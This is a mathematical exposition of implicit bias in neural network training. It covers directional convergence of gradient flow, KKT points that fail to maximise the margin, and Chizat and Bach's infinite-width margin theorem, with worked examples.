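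so sin δ is at most 2√(a − γ̃). At the start this bound is 0.49, and the true value is 0.32. A multiple of √z serves as the desingularising function. On the hat function, by contrast, the path has turned through an angle ω by the time the remaining margin is e^(−ω). The angle is the logarithm of 1 over the remaining margin, which is unbounded, so no Ψ can pay for it.

### Two cases, two inequalities

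To find Ψ for a general network, split the gradient of γ̃ into a radial part of length R and a tangential part of length T. Split the gradient of the loss in the same way, with lengths R_ℒ and T_ℒ. Then

dγ̃/dt = R·R_ℒ + T·T_ℒ and dζ/dt = T_ℒ/ρ,

and dividing gives the margin gained per unit of length:

dγ̃/dζ = ρ (R·R_ℒ/T_ℒ + T).

For ReLU networks, the shortest vector in the Clarke subdifferential replaces the gradient throughout. The chain rule for definable functions makes this legitimate.

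The radial part R is always small. For the exponential loss it equals L·H/ρ^(L+1), where H is the entropy of the examples' shares of the total loss and lies between 0 and log n. Ji and Telgarsky compare T with R and treat two cases.

**T is at least of order ρ^(L/3)·R.** The gradient of γ̃ is then almost entirely tangential, so dγ̃/dζ is at least ½ρ‖∇γ̃‖ once ρ is large. What remains is to bound ρ‖∇γ̃‖ from below by a function of the remaining margin. Ji and Telgarsky prove an unbounded version of the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality for this purpose. For a definable f on a region outside the unit ball, it states that

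Ψ′(f(x)) ‖x‖ ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ 1

wherever f(x) is positive and small and the tangential part of ∇f exceeds the radial part by a factor of order ‖x‖^η, for some fixed η > 0. Here f is a − γ̃ and η is L/3.

The proof looks for the worst points. For each small value of f, it considers the points in the region where ‖x‖‖∇f(x)‖ is within a factor of 2 of its minimum. These points form a definable set. If they run off to infinity, a standard result called the curve selection lemma provides a definable curve x(τ) through them, with ‖x(τ)‖ = τ and f tending to 0. Along this curve f changes at a rate of at most

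τ‖∇f‖ · (1/(cτ^(1+η)) + angular speed of the curve),

where c is a constant. The first term in the brackets has a finite integral because η > 0. The second does too, because a definable curve on the sphere cannot turn for ever. Twice the integral of the brackets from τ to infinity, expressed as a function of f, is the required Ψ. So although the training path need not be definable, the set of points where the margin comes most cheaply is, and that is enough.

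**If T is smaller than this,** both parts of ∇γ̃ are tiny, and θ moves almost straight outwards, with R_ℒ/T_ℒ at least of order ρ^(2L/3). This makes dγ̃/dζ at least of order ρ^(1+L/3)‖∇γ̃‖. The extra power of ρ allows a cruder inequality, with ‖x‖^(1+λ) in place of ‖x‖ for any λ > 0 and no condition on the tangential part. The proof uses the map x ↦ x/‖x‖^(1+λ), which carries the outside of the unit ball into the inside, where the bounded inequality applies. Changing variables back produces the extra factor.

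Near zero, one of the two desingularising functions has the larger derivative throughout, again by definability, and that one works in both cases. (The exponent L/3 is a convenience. Any exponent between 0 and L/2 would do.)

Even without definability, the direction turns only a finite amount during nearly radial motion, because its speed relative to s is T_ℒ/R_ℒ, which is at most of order e^(−2Ls/3) and so has a finite integral. Only the tangential case could therefore make the direction turn endlessly. For the hat function with one training example, H is zero, so R is zero and the flow is always in the tangential case.

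Earlier work on René Thom's conjecture about the direction from which a gradient path approaches its limit contained related inequalities. They required either analytic functions, which excludes ReLU, or structures in which every function grows at most polynomially, which excludes the exponential loss. Ji and Telgarsky therefore had to rebuild much of the theory for functions that have kinks and grow exponentially. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) uses their tangential inequality to study early training.

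### What follows for the classifier

For the exponential and logistic losses, the theorem assumes only Lyu and Li's conditions and definability. Under these assumptions, the direction θ̂ traces a curve of finite length and converges. By Lyu and Li's result, its limit is then the direction of a KKT point.

When the direction converges, every example's normalised margin q_i/ρ^L converges, not just the smallest. For every new input x, f(x)/ρ^L also converges, and if its limit is not zero, the predicted class of x eventually stops changing.

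### Alignment with the gradient

In their second theorem, Ji and Telgarsky prove that the angle between θ and −∇ℒ tends to zero if every margin q_i has a locally Lipschitz gradient as a function of θ. Squared ReLU satisfies this condition, but ReLU and leaky ReLU do not, because their gradients jump at zero. For ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, the paper's results show that the direction converges but not that it aligns with −∇ℒ.

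Alignment is a stronger condition than the KKT conditions. Both make θ a combination of the gradients of the margins, but the KKT conditions require only that some multipliers λ_i achieve this, while alignment requires it of the multipliers in the loss gradient. Those are proportional to e^(−q_i), so differences between margins that are negligible next to ρ^L can change them a great deal.

A linear model on the two-point dataset shows the difference. Let w = (1, b) with b very large, so that its direction is almost exactly the maximum-margin direction (0, 1). The two margins are b/4 + 1 and b/4 − 1, so the second point has e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the first. The negative gradient then points along (−0.76, 0.25), about 72 degrees away from (0, 1), however large b is. Gradient flow corrects this imbalance by pulling the first component of w towards zero, but this correction does not follow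 from (0, 1) being the direction of a KKT point.

Lyu and Li's argument provides arbitrarily late moments when the angle, φ, is small. The question is whether it can open up again in between. Ji and Telgarsky follow the rescaled gradient

g = ∇log(1/ℒ) / ρ^(L−1),

written here for the exponential loss. Its component along θ̂ tends to aL, by an approximate form of Euler's identity, so its length is close to aL/cos φ. If φ grew after a moment of near alignment, ‖g‖ would have to grow as well. They show that ‖g‖² can rise at a rate of at most a constant times ℒρ^(L−2) sin²φ. The smoothed margin rises at a rate of at least a constant times ℒρ^(L−2) tan²φ, and it has only a finite amount left to rise. The total possible increase in ‖g‖² after time t therefore tends to zero, and φ stays small. The bound on the growth of ‖g‖² needs a limit on how fast the gradients of the margins can change, which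 is where the argument breaks down for ReLU.

The alignment theorem does not need definability when the margin is twice continuously differentiable, so it covers the hat function, where φ shrinks like 1/log ρ while the direction keeps circling forever. So neither alignment nor directional convergence follows from the other by general reasoning. Ji and Telgarsky use both to prove a margin guarantee for squared-ReLU networks of finite width, under a condition on how well the neurons cover the sphere.

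### Margins on CIFAR-10

Even when the direction converges, the classifier can change noticeably after it first fits the data. Ji and Telgarsky trained a squared-ReLU network with 10,000 neurons on synthetic points in the plane, and its prediction surface changed visibly after it first classified every point correctly.

For larger networks, they plotted the margin of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 during training. One network was a simplified AlexNet, a convolutional architecture, with its biases removed to make it homogeneous of degree 5, so it meets the theorem's conditions on the network. The other was an unmodified DenseNet, which doesn't meet them because it has skip connections and biases. They trained both with random batches of 512 images, without momentum or weight decay, and divided the step size by the current loss to reach very small losses. They plotted the margins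 against log(n/ℒ) instead of time, so that the effect of a rapidly shrinking step size would not be mistaken for convergence. The curves levelled off for both networks, and a ResNet behaved similarly.

This is encouraging for DenseNet, where no theorem applied at the time, but it is weak evidence about the limit. DenseNet has no natural power of the norm to divide by, so Ji and Telgarsky divided all margins by their median at each moment. The plots thus show whether the margins settle relative to one another. They also cover a small range of norms. For gradient flow on a network of degree 5, a tenfold increase in log(1/ℒ) can raise the norm by at most 58%, because the smoothed margin never falls. A direction that drifted at speed 1/log ρ would look stationary over such a range.

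### Later theorems and open gaps

Two later results relax the homogeneity assumption. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the finite-length theorem to nearly homogeneous networks, including ones with skip connections, once the loss is small enough. In November 2026, Do and colleagues removed both the homogeneity assumption and the loss threshold. They prove that for any definable, continuously differentiable function, the direction of every gradient-flow path has finite total length, whether the path goes to infinity or converges to a point. For networks, the activation and the loss must both be definable and continuously differentiable. Squared ReLU meets this condition, with or without biases, but ReLU and leaky ReLU still need the 2020 theorem because they are not continuously differentiable.

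The fall in the objective controls the square of the tangential gradient, but the length involves its first power, so Do and colleagues face the same obstacle as before. They divide the possible pairs of radius and objective value into finitely many regions. In each region they rescale the objective so that it falls at a rate at least proportional to the angular speed, up to an error that comes from changes in the radius and has a finite total.

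Neither Ji and Telgarsky nor Do and colleagues give a general rate of convergence. In the 2020 proof, Ψ comes from a curve that is shown to exist but not given explicitly, and the curve's shape depends on the network and the data. Even if Ψ were known, finding a rate would also require knowing how fast the remaining margin shrinks. In the example with unequal layers, the angle δ is close to 6/ρ² late in training, or about 3/(4 log t), which is the same slow rate as in the linear theorem. The theorems concern gradient flow, and finite steps need separate arguments.

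Definability applies to functions of finitely many parameters, and Ji and Telgarsky note that it is unclear whether anything similar holds in the infinite-width limit. Chizat and Bach's global result for infinitely wide networks therefore still has to assume that the training path converges. At finite width the direction converges, but not necessarily to one with the largest margin.

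## A stationary direction need not maximise the margin

Gradient flow on a homogeneous network converges in direction to a KKT point of the margin maximisation problem, but for two-layer ReLU networks that point need not be even a local optimum. Vardi and colleagues gave a counterexample in 2021 with only two neurons and two training examples.

### A neuron that never moves

Take the two-point dataset again, x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1, and a network of two ReLU neurons with both layers trained. Suppose that at the start the first neuron is active on both points and has v₁ > 0, while the second is active on neither. The second neuron receives no gradient, so w₂ and v₂ never change.

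The first neuron has to fit both points. As in the linear model, gradient flow pulls w₁ towards the vertical, so its horizontal component never grows in size while the vertical one increases without limit. After division by the growing norm, the horizontal component and the entire second neuron vanish. The limit is the direction of

w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (0, 0), v₂ = 0,

with ‖θ‖² = 8 and normalised margin 1/8.

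The proof shows that training brings the loss below the usual threshold, rather than assuming that it starts there. It also holds at every initialisation scale, so a small initialisation does not prevent this outcome.

The frozen second neuron still affects the classifier. In the limit, the output at an input (a, b) is proportional to max{0, b}, so it is zero when b is negative. For these inputs, the first neuron eventually outputs zero and the network outputs v₂σ(w₂·x), where v₂ and w₂ keep their initial values. Wherever the second neuron is active, the predicted class is the sign of v₂, which is random.

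### The largest margin on two points

Using one neuron per point achieves a margin of 1 with a much smaller norm. Since x₁·x₂ = −15/16, a neuron pointing along x₁ is inactive on x₂, and vice versa. A margin of 1 on x₁ therefore requires v‖w‖‖x₁‖ = 1, where ‖x₁‖ = √17/4. Under this constraint, v² + ‖w‖² has its minimum, 8/√17 ≈ 1.94, at v = ‖w‖. The two neurons together have ‖θ‖² = 16/√17 ≈ 3.88 and a normalised margin of about 0.258, slightly more than twice the margin that training reached.

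No network of any width does better, and a short duality argument proves it. Let θ be any parameter setting with both margins at least 1, and add the two margins:

2 ≤ f(x₁) + f(x₂) = Σ_j v_j [σ(w_j·x₁) + σ(w_j·x₂)] ≤ M Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j‖ ≤ ½ M ‖θ‖².

Here M is the largest value of σ(u·x₁) + σ(u·x₂) over unit vectors u. If u is active on one point only, the sum is at most √17/4 ≈ 1.03. If u is active on both, the sum is u·(0, 1/2), which is at most 1/2. So M = √17/4, and ‖θ‖² is at least 4/M = 16/√17.

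The same argument gives a test for any KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network. We now weight the margins by multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 instead of adding them equally. Let M(λ) be the largest value of |Σ_i λ_i y_i σ(u·x_i)| over unit vectors u. Every θ that satisfies the constraints then has ‖θ‖² ≥ 2Σ_i λ_i / M(λ). At a KKT point, Euler's identity gives ‖θ‖² = 2Σ_i λ_i, so a KKT point with M(λ) ≤ 1 is a global optimum. The limit above has λ₁ = λ₂ = 2 and M(λ) ≈ 2.06, so it fails the test.

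### A small change that helps

Vardi and colleagues show that the limit is not even a local optimum by changing it slightly. For a small ε > 0, let

w₁ = (ε/2, 2 − 2ε), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (−√(2ε), 0), v₂ = √(2ε).

On x₁ the first neuron contributes 1 and the second is inactive. On x₂ the first contributes 1 − 2ε and the second makes up the missing 2ε. Both margins are still exactly 1, but

‖θ‖² = 8 − 4ε + 17ε²/4.

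With ε = 0.01 this is 7.960, at a distance of 0.20 from the limit. Smaller values of ε give improvements arbitrarily close to the limit.

The KKT conditions do not rule out this change because they are first-order. The new weights of the second neuron have size √ε, while its output and its share of ‖θ‖² are both of order ε, so both vanish to first order in the weights. A neuron along x₂ with v = ‖w‖ = s adds s² to ½‖θ‖² and 1.03s² to the margin of x₂. The multiplier λ₂ = 2 is the saving in ½‖θ‖² per unit of margin, so the first neuron can shrink by enough to save 2.06s², which is more than the s² that the second neuron adds.

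### How likely the bad start is

A suboptimal KKT point matters only if training can reach it. In the example from Vardi and colleagues, gradient flow reaches such a point with positive probability under standard random initialisation. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) gives another suboptimal KKT point for ReLU networks, but Vardi and colleagues point out that gradient flow does not reach it from any starting point.

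To compute that probability, suppose the weights are independent and w₁ and w₂ have uniformly random directions. The directions active on both points fill an angle of about 28.1 degrees, or 7.8% of the circle, and so do the directions active on neither. The probability that w₁ is active on both points and w₂ on neither is therefore 0.61%, and requiring v₁ > 0 halves it to 0.30%. If the two neurons can also swap roles, the probability doubles back to 0.61%.

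The loss of margin can be arbitrarily large. If the two points have height h instead of 1/4, the bad start leads to ‖θ‖² = 2/h, whereas one neuron per point requires 4/√(1 + h²). The normalised margin is therefore smaller than the maximum by a factor of √(1 + h²)/(2h), which is 2.06 at h = 1/4 and about 50 at h = 0.01. The bad start has probability ½(arctan(h)/π)², which is positive for any fixed h > 0 but tends to zero as h shrinks and the factor grows. At h = 0.01 it is about five in a million.

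As h increases, the factor reaches 1 at h = 1/√3, where the two inputs are 120 degrees apart. For inputs closer together, the test M(λ) ≤ 1 succeeds, and one neuron active on both points is globally optimal. The example uses h = 1/4, well below this threshold, and all its conditions are strict inequalities, so the stationary direction still fails to maximise the margin if the two inputs move slightly.

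### Linear networks

Without an activation function between the layers, the limit is a global optimum. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already shown in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* that the final classifier of a fully connected linear network of any depth is the maximum-margin separator. They assumed that the loss tends to zero and that the parameters and gradients converge in direction. Ji and Telgarsky later proved the convergence, and Vardi and colleagues built on their results to show that the parameters are also optimal.

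For two layers, write the network as f(x) = v·Wx with a hidden weight matrix W. Gradient flow keeps ‖W‖² − ‖v‖² constant (‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries), so in the limit the two layers have equal norms. Ji and Telgarsky also showed that the layers align, with every row of W parallel to the maximum-margin vector ŵ. Together these give ‖θ‖² = 2‖ŵ‖. Any other setting (W′, v′) that satisfies the constraints computes some separator u, and

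‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖u‖ ≤ ‖v′‖ ‖W′‖ ≤ ½‖θ′‖².

On the two-point data ‖ŵ‖ = 4, so a linear network ends with ‖θ‖² = 8. The ReLU network with the frozen neuron ended with the same value. A ReLU neuron that is active on every example is linear on the data, so that network reached the smallest-norm linear solution, although a non-linear solution with a smaller norm exists.

The guarantee for linear networks requires them to be fully connected. In a diagonal network, each hidden neuron receives a single input coordinate, and the output is Σ_k a_k b_k x_k. This is still a linear classifier, with coefficients β_k = a_k b_k, but the smallest ‖θ‖² that produces β is 2Σ_k |β_k|. A global optimum therefore minimises the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute values, which favours classifiers with few non-zero coefficients.

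Vardi and colleagues train this network on one example, x = (1, 2) with label +1, from a = b = (1, 0). The gradient for a₂ is proportional to b₂ and the gradient for b₂ to a₂, so both stay at zero. The limit is β = (1, 0) with ‖θ‖² = 2, although β = (0, 1/2) achieves the same margin with ‖θ‖² = 1. Moving to a = b = (√(1−ε), √(ε/2)) for small ε > 0 keeps the margin at 1 and lowers ‖θ‖² to 2 − ε, so the limit is again not a local optimum.

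Continuous random initialisation never produces weights that are exactly zero, so this failure is much more fragile than the ReLU one. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, start every weight at the same positive value α, with a positive and a negative copy of each coordinate so that the network initially outputs zero. The loss then always tends to zero on separable data, and the limit for two layers is an ℓ₁ maximum-margin predictor. Getting close to this limit can require an extremely small training loss. On a dataset of three points, they needed a loss of about 10^(−434) when α = 1. For α = 100, the corresponding loss has around four million zeros after the decimal point.

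### Conditions that restore optimality

Both failures leave a neuron with zero weights. For two-layer linear networks without shared weights, the limit is a global optimum if every hidden weight vector is non-zero there.

The proof replaces each neuron by the product u_j = v_j w_j. The margins are linear in these products, and the smallest ‖θ‖² that produces them is 2Σ_j ‖u_j‖, so the margin problem becomes convex. If every u_j is non-zero, the KKT conditions of the two problems agree, so a KKT point of the original problem is a global optimum, as it is for any convex problem. If some u_j = 0, the conditions differ, because the convex problem requires ‖Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i‖ ≤ 1, taken over the inputs of neuron j, whereas a neuron with zero weights satisfies the original conditions automatically.

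Vardi and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because trained networks often have no zero neurons. For diagonal networks, however, it is very restrictive. A pair (a_k, b_k) can be non-zero at a KKT point only if |Σ_i λ_i y_i x_ik| = 1. For the single example (1, 2), two non-zero pairs would require λ = 1 and λ = 1/2 at once, so no KKT point on that dataset, including the global optimum, meets the assumption. The same conflict arises for typical data with more coordinates than examples.

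With ReLU, a stationary direction can fail to maximise the margin even when all the weights are non-zero. One example has four inputs, (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all labelled +1, and four neurons that each start along a different input, with input and output weights of equal size. By symmetry, the neurons keep their directions. In the limit, every w_j equals its own input and every v_j is 1, so ‖θ‖² = 8. Each neuron is exactly on the boundary of being active for two other inputs. If all four hidden weight vectors tilt clockwise, so that the first becomes (ε, 1 − ε) for small ε > 0, each neuron also contributes ε to the output on a neighbouring input. All margins stay at 1, while ‖θ‖² falls to 8 − 8ε + 8ε². By the duality argument, the true minimum is 4√2 ≈ 5.66.

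This tilt changes only the hidden layer. In a linear network, any improvement has to change both layers at once, because each layer of the limit is optimal given the other.

For ReLU, a stronger condition is sufficient, namely that w_j·x_i is non-zero at the limit for every neuron and every example. Small changes then don't alter which neurons are active on which examples, so the convex argument applies and the limit is a local optimum, though not necessarily a global one. For example, add x₃ = (0, −1), also labelled +1, to the two-point data, and start with w₁ = (0, 3), v₁ = 3, w₂ = (0, −2), v₂ = 2. At the limit, the first neuron is active on x₁ and x₂, the second is active on x₃, and ‖θ‖² = 10. If the first neuron were active only on x₁ and the second on x₂ and x₃, a ‖θ‖² of about 5.14 would be enough for the same margin.

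For two-layer networks, the results of Vardi and colleagues are as follows.

| Network and condition at the limit | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no condition | Global optimum | May not be a local optimum |
| Missing connections allowed, no condition | May not be a local optimum | May not be a local optimum |
| No shared weights, every weight vector non-zero | Global optimum | May not be a local optimum |
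| No shared weights, every neuron's input non-zero on every example | Global optimum | Local optimum, possibly not global |
| Shared weights, every neuron's input non-zero on every example | May not be a local optimum | May not be a local optimum |

The last row comes from a small convolutional network, which applies the same weight vector to two patches of the input. In the counterexample the patches are mirror images, and a symmetric initialisation prevents the weight vector from turning towards either patch.

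All of these negative results except the frozen neuron use a hand-picked starting point, and Vardi and colleagues leave open how likely such starts are. Lyu and Li's smoothed margin gives a partial answer for the three-point example. The limit there is a strict local optimum, so every direction on a small sphere around it has a normalised margin lower by at least some fixed amount. Gradient flow never lowers the smoothed margin, so a path that starts close enough to the limit direction, with large enough weights, cannot cross that sphere. A region of starting points therefore leads to the same poor limit. The argument gives no estimate of how large that region is at ordinary weight scales.

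### The same solution in a wider network

Extra neurons do not remove suboptimal KKT points. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, replace one neuron (w, v) by k neurons (c_j w, c_j v), where the c_j are non-negative and their squares sum to 1. The wider network computes the same function with the same ‖θ‖, and if the original point was a KKT point, so is the new one. They also show that gradient flow preserves this correspondence when the loss is smooth in the parameters, which excludes ReLU. For ReLU networks, the result therefore concerns which KKT points exist, not how often training ends at them.

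Splitting a neuron can change whether the point is locally optimal. For the two-point data, we can split the single neuron w = (0, 2), v = 2 into two copies, each with w = (0, √2) and v = √2. The function is the same and ‖θ‖² is still 8, but both neurons are now active on both points, so this KKT point is a local optimum. The point with one full-sized neuron and one zero neuron was not, because the zero neuron can start contributing to the output on x₂ while adding very little to ‖θ‖². A copy pointing straight up would first have to turn through a large angle. Local optimality therefore depends on the parameters, even when the classifier is the same, and a network can be stuck at a local optimum with less than half the attainable margin.

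### Inputs on a line

For one-dimensional inputs, the optimal classifiers are now known exactly. In September 2026 Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, solved the margin problem for networks

f(x) = Σ_j v_j σ(w_j x + b_j)

whose width is free to vary. The graph of f is a broken line, with possible kinks at the points −b_j/w_j. They assume that the label switches at least three times along the line. When the biases b_j count towards the norm, they also assume that the first two runs of equal labels lie to the left of zero and the last two to the right.

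If the norm excludes the biases, the optimal functions are exactly those that take the values ±1 at the two inputs on either side of every switch and bend only within the runs between switches, downwards over positive runs and upwards over negative ones. There are usually infinitely many. If the norm includes the biases, only one of these functions is optimal. It has one kink in each run between two switches, the fewest kinks any correct classifier can have. The second case applies to gradient flow, because a trained bias is a weight on a constant input of 1 and appears in ‖θ‖ like any other weight.

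Knowing the optimum makes it possible to measure how bad other KKT points are. For the inputs −2, −1, 1, 2 with labels +1, −1, +1, −1, one KKT point is

f(x) = 3σ(x + 1) − 3σ(1 − x) − 2.5σ(x + 2) + 2.5σ(2 − x).

On the data, the last two neurons add up to the straight line −5x. Without biases in the norm, the balanced network has ½‖θ‖² equal to the sum of its coefficients, which is 11. The minimum is 6, and four neurons again suffice:

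f(x) = 0.5σ(x + 1) + 2.5σ(−x − 1) − 0.5σ(1 − x) − 2.5σ(x − 1).

This network can produce the same line without increasing its norm. Because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, reversing a neuron changes the function by a straight line and leaves the neuron's norm unchanged. If the norm includes the biases, the first function is still a KKT point after rebalancing, with ½‖θ‖² ≈ 19.7, while the minimum is 8.5. Drabik and colleagues report that it is a strict local optimum in this case.

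Under the same assumptions on the data, adding a skip connection makes every KKT point a global optimum, at any width and whether or not the norm includes the biases. The optimal functions remain the same. The skip connection is an extra term a₀x + b₀ in the output whose two parameters do not count towards the norm. It can represent any straight line without increasing the norm, so neurons are no longer needed for this at a KKT point.

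This theorem is only about the margin problem. The skip connection breaks homogeneity, so Lyu and Li's theorem does not apply, and Drabik and colleagues do not prove that gradient flow on the unregularised loss reaches a KKT point of their problem. They do prove a counterpart for the logistic loss with a small penalty on the squared norm, namely that with a skip connection, every stationary point that classifies the training set correctly is a global minimum. This does not show that training reaches such a point. Without the skip connection, gradient flow does lead to KKT points of the version of the problem with biases in the norm, but it is unknown which of them it reaches from ordinary starting points.

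In experiments on the penalised loss, they trained networks of several widths with Adam on random one-dimensional datasets, using 60 random seeds per setting, and compared the final loss with the exact minimum. Among the runs that classified the training set correctly, those with a skip connection consistently reached the minimum or came close. Without a skip connection, the best runs also reached the minimum, but the average and worst losses were typically well above it.

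## Very wide networks and the largest possible margin

A narrow network can end with a poor margin because none of its neurons can grow in a better direction. An infinitely wide network can start with neurons in every direction. Chizat and Bach proved in 2020 that if the training of such a network converges, the network reaches the largest normalised margin possible at any width. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved that the training does converge.

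### A network as a distribution of neurons

Let z = (w, v) be the weights of one neuron and φ(z, x) = v σ(w·x) its output. For squared ReLU with a fixed output sign s = ±1, z is just w, and φ(z, x) = s σ(w·x)². Chizat and Bach divide the network's output by its width m, so that it stays finite as m grows:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j φ(z_j, x).

The output f(x) is the average of φ(z, x) over the distribution μ of the neurons' weights z, so the order of the neurons does not matter. For a network of width m, μ consists of m equal point masses, while for an infinitely wide network it can be continuous, for instance Gaussian.

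Homogeneity simplifies the description further. A neuron of length r = ‖z‖ in direction u contributes r²φ(u, x), so f depends only on how much squared length lies in each direction. This amount is a measure ν on the unit sphere (one sphere for each sign, in the case of squared ReLU), and

f(x) = ∫ φ(u, x) dν(u).

The total mass of ν is ‖θ‖²/m. Dividing a margin by this mass gives the same normalised margin as before, because the factors of 1/m cancel. The margin problem is now to maximise the smallest y_i f(x_i) over all measures ν with total mass at most 1. The maximum, γ₁, is the largest normalised margin at any width. For ReLU on the two-point dataset, γ₁ = √17/16 ≈ 0.258.

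In this form the problem is convex, because each margin is linear in ν. In the earlier example, averaging the weights of two networks that differed only in the order of their neurons produced a network that output zero. Both networks correspond to the same measure, so averaging their measures leaves the function unchanged. The variation norm of a function is the smallest mass of any ν that produces it, so γ₁ is also the largest margin among functions with variation norm at most 1.

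With n training examples, some optimal ν uses at most n directions, so a network of finite width can represent it. The extra neurons matter only for finding those directions.

A measure ν of mass 1 is a global optimum exactly when there are weights p_i ≥ 0, summing to 1, such that

- ν puts mass only on directions where J(u) = Σ_i p_i y_i φ(u, x_i) reaches its maximum over all directions;
- p_i = 0 unless example i has the smallest margin.

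The KKT conditions for the network's weights are weaker than the global test. They require J to be stationary and have the same value at all the directions in use, but they don't constrain J at other directions. The limit with the frozen ReLU neuron satisfies these conditions but fails the global test.

### How the neurons move

Chizat and Bach run gradient flow on the logarithm of the loss, which follows the same path as ordinary gradient flow at a different speed. For the exponential loss, let p_i(t) be the share of example i in the total loss, and let J_t be the function J with these weights. A neuron of length r and direction u then obeys

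dr/dt = 2r J_t(u) and du/dt = the tangential gradient of J_t at u.

Each neuron turns towards directions with larger J_t, while its squared length grows at rate 4J_t(u). The neurons influence one another only through the loss weights p_i(t).

The distribution μ follows a Wasserstein gradient flow. This is steepest descent in a space of distributions, where the distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons must move to turn one into the other. For finitely many neurons, this is ordinary gradient flow. Chizat and Bach show that as the width m grows, the training paths of finite networks approach the infinite-width path, uniformly over any bounded time period.

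### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem assumes the following:

- φ is homogeneous of degree 2 and balanced, so that for every direction another one produces exactly the opposite output;
- φ is differentiable in the weights with a Lipschitz gradient, and subanalytic, a regularity condition that piecewise polynomials satisfy;
- the functions φ(·, x_i) for the n training inputs are linearly independent, so that the network can fit any labels;
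- the loss has an exponential tail, and its slope stays away from zero on misclassified examples;
- at the start, every open region of the sphere contains some mass;
- the normalised measure, ν_t divided by its mass, converges to a single limit;
- the loss weights p_i(t) converge.

The limit of the normalised measure is then a global optimum of the margin problem.

Squared ReLU with fixed output signs satisfies the conditions on φ, while ReLU fails only the differentiability condition. With biases, linear independence holds whenever the training inputs are distinct. A Gaussian initialization covers every direction. The theorem does not require the loss to be convex. Unlike Lyu and Li's theorem, it also does not assume that training has already classified the data correctly, since the proof shows that the loss tends to zero.

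The two convergence assumptions are the weak point, and Chizat and Bach call proving them an open question. Measures of mass 1 on the sphere form a compact set, so limit points always exist, but a proof that there is only one is still missing.

### Why the limit is a global optimum

Because the loss weights converge, J_t converges to a fixed function J∞. Linear independence ensures that J∞ is not zero everywhere, so, by balance, its maximum M is positive.

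Let K be the region of directions where J∞ is at least M − δ, for a small δ > 0. By a version of Sard's theorem, which requires subanalyticity, we can choose δ so that the gradient of J∞ does not vanish on the boundary of K. Late in training, neurons at that boundary move inwards, so no mass leaves K, and the mass inside grows at a rate of at least 4(M − 2δ). In the region where J∞ is below M − 4δ, mass grows at a rate of at most 4(M − 3δ), and none enters from outside. The fraction of the total mass in this second region therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4δt).

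This comparison requires some mass in K. The initial distribution has mass there, and the flow cannot remove all of it because at each time the flow is a smooth, invertible map of the sphere. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the limiting measure lies entirely where J∞ = M.

The growing mass also drives the loss to zero and all margins to infinity. As in the linear case, this means that only the examples with the smallest normalised margin keep any weight in the limit. Both optimality conditions hold, which guarantees a global optimum because the problem is convex.

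Degree 2 is essential here because it makes a neuron's relative growth rate independent of its length and proportional to J(u), the quantity that an optimal measure must maximise. For degree L, the length obeys dr/dt = L r^(L−1) J(u), so if L = 3, a long neuron in a mediocre direction can outgrow a short one in the best direction.

For squared ReLU on the two-point dataset with equal loss weights, J is 1/16 for a neuron pointing straight up and 17/32 for one pointing along x₁ or x₂. Mass along x₁ therefore grows by a factor of e^(15t/8) relative to mass pointing up, so it eventually dominates, however little of it there is at the start. At the optimum, half the mass lies along each input and γ₁ = 17/32.

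Suppose instead that all the neurons start with identical weights. They have the same velocity and so stay identical, which means that even an infinitely wide network behaves like a single neuron. A single neuron must be active on both points to classify them correctly, so its normalised margin is at most 1/16, 8.5 times smaller than γ₁.

The theorem implies that, under the same assumptions on the infinite-width flow, the normalised margin of a finite network tends to γ₁ as width and time go to infinity, with the limits taken in either order. Once a wide network is close to γ₁, a version of the smoothed margin can fall by at most n divided by the current mass, so the network stays close. The bad starts at width 2 therefore do not prevent sufficiently wide networks with randomly drawn neurons from getting close to γ₁, but the result does not specify how wide they must be.

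### A partial theorem for ReLU

For ReLU, φ has no derivative where w = 0 or where w·x_i = 0. Chizat and Bach avoid the first problem by starting every neuron with ‖w‖ = |v|. Gradient flow preserves this equality, so w can be zero only if v is too. They avoid the second by replacing the training set with a continuous distribution of inputs with bounded density, in which the two classes lie a positive distance apart. Averaging over this distribution smooths out the kinks from individual inputs.

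They prove that a Wasserstein gradient flow exists in this setting, but not that it is unique. Its limit maximises the margin over the whole input distribution under the same two convergence assumptions and a third. The third assumption is that the functions J_t converge uniformly together with their gradients, and that the values J∞ takes at its stationary points form a set of measure zero.

Chizat and Bach describe the extra condition as arguably too strong. It requires J∞ to have a continuous gradient, which fails if the loss weights concentrate on finitely many inputs, as they always do with an ordinary training set. The theorem for ReLU therefore does not yet apply to such training sets.

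### The missing convergence proof

Ji and Telgarsky's convergence theorem covers squared-ReLU networks of any finite width, but it relies on definability, which may have no counterpart at infinite width. Taking a limit of finite networks does not extend the theorem either, because they provably track the infinite network only over bounded times. Wider networks might take longer to converge in direction, and the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz argument does not bound that time.

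The finite-width theorem also doesn't show that the loss weights p_i converge. If the gradients of several margins are linearly dependent, different weights can produce the same overall gradient, so the direction can converge even if the weights don't. Ji and Telgarsky therefore work with limit points of the weights. Chizat and Bach's proof would have to be changed to do the same, because it needs one region K that traps mass at all late times, and the best directions could keep moving if the weights kept changing.

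Later work has extended the theory without closing this gap. In their 2021 review, *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, Bach and Chizat still had to assume that the flow converges. They add that known estimates of how many neurons are needed to approximate the infinite-width flow grow exponentially with training time.

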